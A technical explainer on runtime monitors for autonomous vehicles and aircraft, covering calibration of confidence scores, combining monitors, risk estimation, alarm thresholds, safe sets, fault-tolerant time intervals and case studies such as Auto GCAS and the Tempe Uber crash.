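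Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real monitor would not have the unfamiliar ones to train on. On the harder image sets, even this classifier could not separate the two cleanly, so the features lacked the information needed to do so. Keeping only the most useful features raised the area under the curve by more than 0.10 on average. But the features that helped with one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and engineers do not know in advance which unfamiliar images the system will receive. Larger models and training on examples of outliers did not remove the mismatch. Methods that model the images directly can also fail, because they sometimes assign a higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

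Even with a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, we would not know how their unfamiliarity affects safety. A new roadside advertisement, for instance, may make an image unusual without affecting the detection of pedestrians. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) note that it is unclear how far an out-of-distribution image of a stop sign invalidates a guarantee that the car will not collide with anything.

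The effect of a confidence score depends on what the system does with it, as the simulated braking system SMIRK shows. Borg and colleagues class its anomaly detector as run-time error detection, also known as "safe fail". But SMIRK brakes only for images that pass the detector. This is a sensible defence against braking for a traffic cone, but it also meant that SMIRK treated the construction worker, whom the detector kept rejecting as unfamiliar, as if no pedestrian were there. The system could instead have used these rejections as evidence against the assumption that the camera images resemble the training data, and slowed the car down.

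Borg and colleagues also report that simulated training images limit the validity of the negative examples (objects that are not pedestrians) in particular. SMIRK's success with cones and spheres is therefore weak evidence of how its anomaly detector would respond to a pushchair or a mailbox.

### Turning a score into a probability

A score of 0.8 is a usable probability only if the assumption holds on about 80% of the occasions when the monitor reports 0.8. This agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies is called calibration. Let M be the monitor's output and A the event that the assumption holds. Ruchkin and colleagues use two main measures of error:

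expected calibration error = E[ |Pr(A | M) − M| ]

conservative calibration error = max_p [ p − Pr(A | M = p) ]

The expected error is the average gap, in either direction, between the monitor's confidence and the actual probability that the assumption holds. The conservative error is the largest amount by which the confidence exceeds the actual probability at any confidence level. If it is zero or less, the monitor is never overconfident and is called conservative. Ruchkin and colleagues introduced the conservative error on the grounds that missed alarms are unsafe and false alarms are safe. That is a simplification, because an unnecessary emergency stop can also cause an accident.

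Suppose a monitor reports 0.9 confidence 80% of the time and 0.3 the rest of the time. The assumption holds in 85% of the first group of cases and 50% of the second. The expected error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. The conservative error is 0.05, because the monitor's confidence is too high only when it reports 0.9.

Good calibration alone does not make a monitor useful. In this example the assumption holds 78% of the time overall, so a monitor that always reported 0.78 would have no calibration error but would never warn anyone. A monitor also needs a high area under the curve, which means it tends to report higher values when the assumption holds than when it fails.

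Engineers can correct a badly calibrated monitor without changing its internal workings. Ruchkin and colleagues use Platt scaling, which replaces each output m with

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c · log(m / (1 − m)) + d))

Engineers choose c and d to fit past cases in which they know both the monitor's output and whether the assumption held. They can make the monitor more cautious by penalizing overconfidence more heavily in the fit. Past cases are easy to label in a simulator, but on a real road someone has to find out afterwards whether the assumption held, which is the information the monitor was supposed to supply. Calibration also applies only to conditions like those in the past cases. A monitor calibrated in summer may be overconfident in snow, so relying on it adds a further assumption that operating conditions resemble those used for calibration.

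### Confidence composition

Calibrated monitors give the probability that each assumption holds, but the operator wants to know whether the whole safety argument still applies. Confidence composition, a method by Ruchkin and colleagues, connects the two in three steps.

First, engineers prove that the system is safe under explicit assumptions. Verification software calculates every state that the system, including its neural network controller, could reach. The proof needs limits on where the system starts, how it moves and how wrong its sensors can be. To find these limits, engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into small boxes and try to prove safety for each box. The assumption is then that the system's actual starting state and parameters fall within one of the boxes where the proof succeeded. The result has the form of Rushby's theorems.

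Second, engineers split this combined assumption into parts they can monitor, and build and calibrate a monitor for each. They write a logical formula for how the parts combine. If safety requires both a sound starting position and accurate sensors, the formula is A₁ ∧ A₂ ("A₁ and A₂"). If either of two redundant sensors is enough, it is A₁ ∨ A₂ ("A₁ or A₂").

Third, they combine the monitors' outputs according to the formula. For "and", the simplest rule is to multiply the probabilities. If two independent assumptions each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

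Without assuming independence, two assumptions that each hold with probability 0.7 could both hold with any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, and the individual monitors cannot narrow this range. For example, suppose each assumption fails on 30 of 100 journeys. If both always fail on the same journeys, both hold on the other 70, and the joint probability is 0.7. If they never fail together, at least one fails on 60 journeys, and the joint probability is 0.4.

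Ruchkin and colleagues describe independence as a conservative simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of violation, but whether it is conservative depends on the formula that combines the assumptions. If two assumptions each hold with probability 0.7 and both must hold, independence gives a joint probability of 0.49. This is too cautious when a shared cause makes them fail together, which raises the joint probability towards 0.7. Multiplying is dangerous when the assumptions tend to fail at different times, because it then overestimates the joint probability. For redundant sensors, where only one of the two must work, a shared cause is the dangerous case. Independence gives a probability of 0.91 that at least one works, but if the same fog disables both, the true figure is 0.7.

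### The end-to-end bound

The combined monitor estimates whether the assumptions hold, but the operator cares about safety. Let M_C be the combined monitor's output and Φ the event that the system stays safe. The main theorem of Ruchkin and colleagues states that

expected calibration error of M_C with respect to Φ ≤ e₁ + e₂ + e₃

The term e₁ bounds how often the real system stays safe when it behaves in ways the model does not cover. The term e₂ bounds how often the modelled system stays safe when the assumptions are false. The term e₃ bounds the combined monitor's expected calibration error in estimating whether the assumptions hold.

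Staying safe when the assumptions fail adds to the error because the monitor treats their failure as danger. A car driving at dusk on an empty road has lost its daylight assumption but is still safe, so a monitor that reports low confidence there is wrong about safety. If e₁ is 0.05, e₂ is 0.10 and e₃ is 0.05, the reported confidence differs from the true chance of safety by at most 0.20 on average, though it may differ by more on a particular occasion.

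A second theorem covers only overstatement. If the combined monitor overstates the probability of the assumptions by at most e, it overstates the chance of safety by at most e. The terms e₁ and e₂ drop out because an unexpectedly safe outcome makes the estimate too cautious. This guarantee is more useful for a safety case, but e is hard to make small. Even when two perfectly calibrated monitors are combined by multiplying their outputs, the proven limit on e is 0.25. A product of 0.5 implies only that each monitor reports at least 0.5. If both assumptions had that probability, the chance that both hold would be 0.25, which is 0.25 below the product.

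### Two case studies

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. The first is the mountain car, a standard exercise for learning algorithms. An underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough speed to climb the opposite one, and it counts as safe if it reaches the top within 110 time steps. The first assumption is that the car's starting position and the sensor noise lie in the region covered by the proof, and the second is that the car moves as the model predicts on the gentler of two slopes. In some of the 2,002 runs, the steeper slope broke the second assumption.

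The second system is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline, based on a challenge problem from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. It counts as safe if it stays between 10 and 50 metres from the pipe for the next 30 seconds. One monitor keeps many guesses about the vehicle's position and heading, weights them by how well they explain the readings, and reports the share of the weight inside the verified region. The other tests whether the latest readings are consistent with the model. In a third of the 194 runs, on average, a fin jammed and the vehicle could not turn as sharply as the model predicted.

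The table shows how well each monitor, after neutral calibration, predicted safety itself. A higher area under the curve and lower errors are better.

| Monitor | Car: area under curve | Car: expected error | Car: conservative error | Vehicle: area under curve | Vehicle: expected error | Vehicle: conservative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption alone | 0.699 | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.796 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
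| Second assumption alone | 0.674 | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.659 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of the two | 0.784 | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.821 | 0.107 | 0.184 |

The product clearly helped with the mountain car. With the underwater vehicle, it raised the area under the curve by only 0.025 over the better single monitor and barely changed the expected error. In each system, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points at at least one confidence level.

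The assumptions were well chosen, because the system usually failed when they were violated. The mountain car still succeeded in 18% of those cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%. The end-to-end bound, however, is loose. The car's 18% success rate implies that e₁ + e₂ is at least about 0.18, and the product's error in estimating the assumptions was 0.087, so the bound is at least about 0.27, roughly twice the measured error of 0.129.

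Calibrating for caution had mixed results. For the underwater vehicle, the conservative error of the product fell to −0.08, so on average across the trials it no longer overstated safety, but its expected error rose from 0.107 to 0.31. For the mountain car, the conservative error barely changed, because one of the monitors became more cautious on average but less cautious when it reported 90% or more, which is when an operator would rely on it most. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such a monitor as an early warning rather than as the final judgment of safety.

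Rules that learn how to combine the monitors from joint data, recorded from both monitors at once, sometimes did much better. For the underwater vehicle, one such rule reached an area under the curve of 0.917, compared with 0.821 for the product. Joint data can show how the monitors and assumptions depend on each other, but engineers who use it lose the convenience of developing each monitor separately.

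The error bounds for combining monitors cover only two assumptions, and a real safety case has many more. The bounds also require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known, and each monitor to contain all the relevant information about its assumption. If nine monitors, as many as in the object detector example of Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, each gave a confidence of 0.95, multiplying these values would give 0.63, but the true joint probability could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.95. The method also needs a formal proof about the whole system, which is feasible for a small model of an underwater vehicle but much harder for a car in traffic.

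Researchers still aim to combine proofs with monitors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, includes assumptions and limits on uncertainty among the things to monitor. It proposes using large general-purpose models to help translate requirements and verification results into candidate monitoring rules.

### Estimating risk without a proof

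Two projects from the same period estimated the danger from simulation data, so they didn't need a formal proof. The ReSonAte framework of Hartsell and colleagues starts from a bow-tie diagram, a standard drawing in hazard analysis, with threats on the left, the loss of control (the "top event") in the middle, and consequences on the right. Barriers lie along the paths between them.

In the main example, a simulated car drives through a city. The threats are pedestrians crossing and other vehicles in its path, and the top event is that the car approaches an obstruction too fast. The first barrier is the learned controller, which should slow down in time. The second is an emergency brake that uses radar. For each threat, the rate R of collisions in a given state s is

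R(collision | s) = R(threat | s) × P(controller fails | s) × P(brake fails | s)

The framework adds up the results for all threats. The state s includes the weather, known faults and the outputs of the monitors, such as the detectors for blurred or blocked cameras and the out-of-distribution detector for bright scenes. Engineers measure how often the controller fails at different out-of-distribution scores, so the score can be used to estimate the risk of failure.

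Suppose the car meets two obstructions a minute, the controller fails at one in ten of them, and the brake fails at one in five. The expected rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04 collisions a minute, or one every 25 minutes. If a camera blurs and the controller's failure rate rises to 0.4, the expected rate rises to 0.16, or about one collision every six minutes.

Hartsell and colleagues estimated the learned controller's failure rates from 300 simulated scenarios, then compared predicted with actual collisions in 608 simulated runs. Predicted and actual rates rose together, although the framework overestimated when it predicted more than one collision a minute. Its changing estimates fit the outcomes better than a fixed rate did, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The comparison was demanding because the fixed rate was the true average over the same runs, which nobody could have known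 beforehand. The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs added about 0.2 seconds per cycle.

The car averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, which is extremely unsafe, but such frequent collisions made the failure rates easy to estimate. A roadworthy car crashes so rarely that ordinary random simulation would yield almost no data, and Hartsell and colleagues leave methods for finding rare failures to future work.

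The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently. Heavy rain can impair both the camera and the radar, but if the system measures the rain, each failure rate already reflects it. An unmeasured common cause is more serious. In the example above, if the controller failed only when the brake also failed, the rate would be 0.2 collisions a minute instead of 0.04.

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, estimate confidence in one claim about the system as a whole. In their example, an unmanned aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline. The claim is that the aircraft is actually within 2 metres of the centreline. They call the probability that this claim is true an assurance measure.

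A dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence each other over time, calculates the probability that the aircraft is outside the limit. It combines the aircraft's probable position a moment ago, the neural network's previous estimates, the current image and the output of an out-of-distribution detector. When the detector rejects the image, the model gives the image less weight, and the range of likely positions widens. The model can also run forward without new images to forecast the probability about two seconds ahead. The software treats the claim as no longer holding when the probability reaches 30%, a threshold that the project's engineers chose by judgement.

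Asaadi and colleagues compared this model with the neural network's own position estimates in a flight simulator. The project's industrial partners had trained one version of the network on clear mornings and afternoons, and the researchers tested it under an overcast midday sky. The network detected only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was more than 2 metres from the line. The Bayesian model detected 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases in which the aircraft was within 2 metres. On clear late mornings, the Bayesian model detected 80% of the cases beyond 2 metres, and the network detected 20%.

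This is strong evidence that a separate model can detect errors that the network's output does not reveal, but it comes from a few simulated conditions. The Bayesian model was also trained on about 37,000 images, so its confidence depends on how well those images represent the runway in use.

### Confidence for each situation

Even a large set of test data can give a misleading probability if it mixes easy and hard conditions, as SMIRK's images of partly hidden pedestrians showed. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore divides the operational design domain into situations, such as a clear day or a rainy night, keeping a separate estimate for each.

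Each estimate has three parts that add up to one: belief that the component works, disbelief, and uncertainty. With r successes and f failures,

belief = r / (r + f + 2), disbelief = f / (r + f + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + f + 2)

To get a single probability, CUBICS adds half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives (r + 1) / (r + f + 2). Hartsell and colleagues used the same rule for their barriers, but CUBICS also reports the uncertainty, so an engineer can tell a probability based on thousands of cases from one based on ten.

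Herd and colleagues applied this to a recent object detector, YOLOv12, on the 10,000 validation images of a public driving dataset. The table shows the results for people.

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated chance of detection | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
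| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure of 0.653 is almost exactly right for a clear day and far too high for fog at dawn or dusk. With only 22 people in the foggy images, the true chance of detection there could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.44, but even 0.44 is well below the overall figure. This justifies keeping the car out of such fog or collecting more data, although Herd and colleagues did not test either response.

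It may also be uncertain which situation the system is in. CUBICS then weights the estimate for each situation by that situation's probability. If a clear day and fog at dusk were equally likely, the chance of detection would be about 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.45. CUBICS divides new evidence in the same way. If one situation has a probability of 80% and another has a probability of 20%, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in the first and 0.2 in the second.

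Misidentifying the situation distorts estimates most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to fog, even a small share visibly raised the estimate for fog, because there were so few real foggy cases to outweigh them. The number of situations also grows quickly with the number of features used to describe the surroundings. Ten features with three values each would make 59,049 situations, most of them with no data.

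These figures need careful interpretation in a safety case. CUBICS counts a distant, half-hidden person the same as one directly in front of the car, so a detection rate of 65% does not mean the car would hit a third of pedestrians. CUBICS also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and never discounts old results, so it would respond slowly if the detector deteriorated. The dataset has labels for every visible person, but a car in operation would need some other way to discover whom it had missed.

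### What a detection rate counts

Some monitors return only a yes or no, and their developers report how often the answer was right. For example, *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports that its framework, FAME, "detected 93.5% of critical safety violations" in a driving simulator. Like NASA's tools for the Troupe rovers, FAME turns a written requirement into a running monitor, which here checks a learned component's inputs and outputs.

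In the test, any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%).

The figure is therefore a share of failed runs and doesn't directly measure how many collisions the monitor would prevent. In one of the 29, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian and the confidence score dropped for three frames, although the detector never lost the person entirely. In another, glare made the detector miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row, which is far more dangerous, but both runs count equally. The sample is also small, so with 29 successes out of 31, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from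 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, from which Yang and Wang calculate that the true false alarm rate is probably below 3.6% of runs. A rate near that limit could still be too high for a car that makes several journeys a day.

Evidence from systems in use is scarce across the field. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how developers put responsible-AI principles into practice and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

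The two failures that FAME missed had the same cause. The detector confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so a requirement about objects classified as pedestrians did not apply. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must not classify an actual pedestrian as a statue. A test program can check that rule in a simulator, which records what every object really is. On the road, the monitor would need another way to identify pedestrians, such as a heat-sensing camera, and would then depend on the assumption that this second source is right.

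## Deciding when a violation triggers action

A monitor's output has no effect until a trigger turns it into a decision to act. In a self-driving car, for example, the monitor might be a light meter that reports 900 lux, and the trigger might be the rule "hand over to the driver below 1,000 lux". Even if one part is right, an error in the other, such as a dirty meter or a limit that is too low, can make the car hand over at the wrong time. One monitor can also feed several triggers, such as one that switches on the headlights and another that ends self-driving when it gets darker still.

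### Graded responses

A trigger can choose among responses of increasing severity.

| Response | When it suits | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The violation does no immediate harm, or the evidence is weak | Someone's time to review the record |
| Warn | A person can check or correct the problem in time | Attention, and trust in later warnings |
| Restrict | The system is still safe within narrower limits, such as a lower speed | Slower or reduced service |
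| Hand over | A person is ready to take control | An interruption, and the risk of the handover itself |
| Stop | No milder response is safe | A lost journey, and perhaps a rear-end collision |

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was designed to respond in stages when one of its assumptions was about to fail. According to the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, the car could drive itself only on routes that Uber had mapped. It sounded an alert before it left the mapped area, and if the operator did not take over, it sounded another and gradually slowed down. For the assumption about weather, Uber relied on the operator to notice heavy rain or snow.

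Ordinary cars grade their responses too. Some diagnostic monitors only record symptoms for a mechanic, some light a warning lamp, and some require action by the whole vehicle. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) recommends reviewing all of these when automation replaces the driver. A warning lamp is useless if nobody sees it, and the original design may have relied on the driver to notice certain faults.

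The available responses also determine how much information the trigger needs. Rushby points out that a jet engine allows only four: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down or discharge its fire extinguisher. Diagnosing a fault more precisely than is needed to choose among these has no benefit.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that an assumption fails in one hour out of every 10,000. A monitor checks it hourly, catches 99% of violations, and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the hours when the assumption holds. In 10,000 hours the monitor will raise about one true alarm and ten false ones. The probability that a given alarm is real is

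(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

or about one in eleven. The monitor is accurate, but violations are so rare that even a small error rate over the other 9,999 hours produces most of the alarms.

Catching every violation would hardly change this figure. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would make about half of the alarms real. More frequent checks produce more false alarms unless the false alarm rate per check falls in proportion. For example, a camera system that processes ten images a second with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per image would raise 36 false alarms an hour.

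Engineers often respond by requiring two checks to raise an alarm before the trigger fires. If the checks are independent and each has the error rates above, the trigger still catches 98% of violations, and about 99% of its alarms are real. But two readings from one camera are rarely independent, because glare that causes a false alarm in the first will probably cause one in the second. The system also may not have time to wait for another reading.

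### Setting the threshold from the costs

Even an alarm that is probably false can justify action. Let p be the probability that the assumption is violated, given the monitor's output. Let C_false be the cost of acting needlessly and C_miss the extra cost of failing to act on a real violation. Acting is cheaper on average when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which means

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

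If missing a violation is 100 times as harmful as responding needlessly, the threshold for responding is about 1%. The alarm in the example has a 9% chance of being real, which is well above that threshold. By the same rule, Asaadi and colleagues' 30% threshold for the taxiing aircraft is right only if missing a real deviation is about 2.3 times as harmful as responding needlessly.

With several responses available, the trigger should pick the one with the lowest expected cost. The figures below are invented.

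| Response | Cost if the assumption holds | Cost if it is violated |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 5 | 200 |
| Stop | 50 | 50 |

Logging has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a violation is below 0.6%, slowing down when it is between 0.6% and 23%, and stopping when it is above 23%. An alarm with a 9% chance of being real therefore justifies slowing down but not stopping.

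The calculation needs a well-calibrated probability. The combined monitors that Ruchkin and colleagues tested overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points at some confidence levels, an error far larger than a 1% threshold. With errors this large, engineers can still use the rule to judge whether to raise or lower the threshold, but not to set its exact value.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how people react to it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes Auto GCAS, a system that takes control of a fighter aircraft when it is about to hit the ground. During its development, one pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn it off, and the disabled system could then no longer prevent crashes. The designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and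 prevent collisions". False alarms matter far less for lift doors, because a needless reopening takes a few seconds, while a person the doors fail to detect may be injured.

In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would consider a nuisance by having them fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The results led to a limit of 1.5 seconds. An activation does not count as a nuisance if the aircraft would have hit the ground had the recovery started 1.5 seconds later, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also select a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers but gives less protection.

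Auto GCAS does not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because with faulty navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. In effect, it does nothing when the monitor's verdict is "unknown", which is reasonable while a pilot is flying the aircraft. A driverless car has nobody to take over, so the same verdict should usually make it slow down or stop.

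### The point after which no fallback helps

A trigger normally runs many times a second, so it can postpone the decision until a later run. Later runs often have better evidence, but if the trigger waits too long, no fallback can prevent the harm.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no safety rule now from states in the safe set, from which a given fallback can still keep the system out of danger. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour has not crashed yet, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

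In their simplest model, a car drives straight towards a wall. Its position x₁ is zero at the wall and negative in front of it, x₂ is its speed towards the wall, and its acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1. Full braking stops the car in a distance of x₂²/2, and the distance available is −x₁. A car moving towards the wall is therefore safe while

h = −2x₁ − x₂² ≥ 0

The quantity h is the safety margin. At speed 3 the car needs 4.5 units of distance to stop, so if it is 4.4 units from the wall, a collision is inevitable. The safe set also depends on the fallback, because a fallback that brakes with half the force needs 9 units.

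No real fallback starts instantly. Suppose the brakes take hold 0.5 time units after the trigger fires, and the main controller accelerates fully in the meantime, which is the worst case.

1. During the delay the car travels 3 × 0.5 + ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 1.625 units.
2. Its speed rises to 3.5.
3. Braking from that speed takes 3.5²/2 = 6.125 units.
4. The trigger must therefore fire at least 7.75 units from the wall.

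The trigger exists because engineers cannot rely on the main controller to hold its speed during the delay. If they could, 6 units would be enough.

The general rule is to switch to the fallback when h falls to a chosen value ε. (Hobbs and colleagues print the inequality the other way round, as h ≥ ε, but their explanation requires h ≤ ε, since they say that the backup controller takes over near the boundary.) At speed 3 and 7.75 units from the wall, h is 15.5 − 9 = 6.5, so ε must be 6.5. For a delay τ, the same reasoning gives

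ε = 4x₂τ + 2τ²

The necessary margin therefore grows with speed. At speed 1, a margin of 2.5 is enough, and the trigger need not fire until the car is 1.75 units from the wall. Using a margin of 6.5 at every speed would make the slow car brake at 3.75 units, more than twice as far away as necessary.

### Explicit and look-ahead triggers

The wall example uses an explicit trigger. Engineers calculate the safe set beforehand, so the software only has to evaluate a formula. For a system with many variables, engineers may be unable to calculate the safe set, or may find only a cautious approximation that makes the trigger fire too early.

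Before passing on a command, a look-ahead trigger predicts the state the command would lead to and simulates the fallback from there. It accepts the command only if the simulated path breaks no safety rule and ends in a state already known to be safe, such as standing still in front of the wall.

Suppose the software checks every 0.1 units of time and the main controller asks for full acceleration at speed 3. If the car is 5.2 units from the wall, the command would leave it 4.895 units away at speed 3.1 at the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 4.805 units, so the software accepts the command. At 4.9 units from the wall, the same command would leave only 4.595 units, which is too little. The software rejects the command and brakes at once, and the car stops 0.4 units short of the wall.

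A look-ahead trigger adapts easily to change, because a new obstacle requires a new simulation rather than a new safe set. However, predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and a simulation that checks only separate moments can miss a violation between them. To allow for uncertainty, engineers can simulate a range of possible paths and fire the trigger if any is unsafe.

Auto GCAS works this way. It continually predicts the path of a standard recovery, in which the aircraft rolls level and pulls up, and starts the recovery when that path comes too close to the mapped terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or three radio calls from the instructor. Auto GCAS then recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet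 above the ground.

How far ahead a trigger should predict is a design choice. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested this choice in a driving simulator by giving the car faulty commands, such as one to skip a required checkpoint. Their trigger rejected any command that it predicted would lead to unsafe driving or make the mission impossible within a set number of steps.

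| Steps ahead | Missions completed | Fallbacks per run | Acceptable commands rejected in fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 16.8 | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 15.4 | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 5.2 | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 5.5 | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 5.5 | 2% |

Without such a trigger, the car completed 44% of its missions. Looking four steps ahead was much better than looking two, and looking further added almost nothing. The last column is weak evidence because the success rates in the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs. The drop at eight steps may therefore be chance.

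Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed missions, 24 of which involved unsafe driving. In all 30, the fallback activated but could not rescue the mission. They attribute most of these failures to a weak fallback, not to poor detection. But their trigger simulates the planner's command and never checks whether the fallback would succeed. Hobbs and colleagues define a fallback's safe set to exclude any state from which the fallback fails. By that definition, the vehicle had already left the safe set when the trigger fired, so it fired too late for that fallback.

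### A time budget for detection, decision and response

Car makers express the same limit in terms of time. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, uses the fault-tolerant time interval. As Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain, this is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the rule for dividing it up:

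detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection includes confirming the fault, so a trigger that waits for a second reading uses part of the same time budget. The reaction lasts until the vehicle reaches a safe state. In *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the scheme to networks of connected devices, the reaction ends once the system is in a "controlled state".

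That end point matters when the fallback takes time. Suppose that the car in the wall example is 12 units away at speed 3 when a fault makes it accelerate fully. It will hit the wall after 2.74 units of time, but the brakes must take hold within 1.06 units, because after that the car can no longer stop in time. The time allowed for detection and decision therefore has to end when the car leaves the safe set. If engineers treated the car as controlled once the brakes were on, the inequality would seem to allow the whole 2.74 units for detecting the fault and starting to brake.

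The Tempe crash shows how quickly the time available to respond can run out. Radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased the record of her movement. It took 4.4 seconds to recognise an emergency, which left 1.2 seconds before impact. The trigger then held back braking for one second, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and the operator received no alert during that second. This left 0.2 seconds for the response.

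When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour, a little over 20 metres from the pedestrian. The software limited how hard and how abruptly the car could brake. A simple calculation gives a stopping distance of about 40 metres within those limits. The NTSB reports that the Tempe police determined the car could physically brake harder on that road, at an average of 0.92 g, which would stop it in about 21 metres if the brakes responded instantly. The software's fallback therefore could no longer avoid the collision, and even a perfect fallback could barely have done so. Removing the one-second delay would have alerted the operator sooner, but automatic braking would still not have prevented the impact. The software was also designed not to brake hard only to soften an unavoidable crash, and the company changed this afterwards.

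Fallbacks that depend on starting new software can also be slow. *A Multilayered Security Infrastructure for Connected Vehicles* (2023) applies the same intervals to cyberattacks on a car. Managing and starting the software containers used in the response took up to 1.71 seconds, not counting the time to detect the attack. A car at 100 km/h travels about 47 metres in 1.71 seconds.

The time budget is hardest to meet when the system cannot reach a safe state at once. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) calls a system fail-safe if it has a safe state, and fail-operational if it has none and must keep working despite a fault. A self-driving car at speed cannot simply switch itself off. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) therefore requires the logic that chooses between normal and fallback operation to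 choose correctly within the fault-tolerant time interval. This logic must also meet the standard's strictest integrity level.

Engineers have to estimate the interval before they can divide it, and the standard offers limited help with either task. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) reports "very little guidance" on dividing it. Jones and colleagues add that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs but have to judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, based on factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility, and define the start of the hazardous event as the moment the score passes a threshold. The interval is the shortest time measured from fault to threshold. People still have to choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction, hazard, driving situation and effect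 (such as a side collision).

Applying the interval to violated assumptions also goes beyond its original purpose. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. A detector that needs daylight has not malfunctioned when dusk falls. ISO is revising the standard, and the new vocabulary was still a working draft in March 2026. The same arithmetic applies to violated assumptions, but it is harder to say when the interval begins. A broken sensor fails at a particular moment, whereas light fades gradually and an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian may appear without any change in the car. Engineers can set the trigger to fire before a slow change violates the assumption, but for sudden changes they have to assume that the violation begins at the worst possible moment.

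### Returning to normal operation

Another rule must determine when the fallback ends. An unlatched trigger returns control to the main controller as soon as the condition that fired it clears. In the wall example, braking slows the car, which lowers ε, the margin it needs. Once ε drops below h, the main controller resumes and accelerates until the two values meet again and the brakes come back on. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this rapid switching, called chatter, can wear out machinery, interrupt other components and make passengers uncomfortable.

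One remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and returning from it. The car might start braking when h falls to ε and return control only when it has slowed enough for h to be at least 2ε. The gap prevents small fluctuations from switching the controller back and forth, but it also keeps the fallback in control for longer.

A latched trigger keeps the fallback active until the system meets a separate release condition. That condition may be the end of a fixed period, a particular system state or a decision by a person who has assessed the problem. Auto GCAS holds its recovery until the aircraft is on a course that clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. Other systems require a supervised computer reset.

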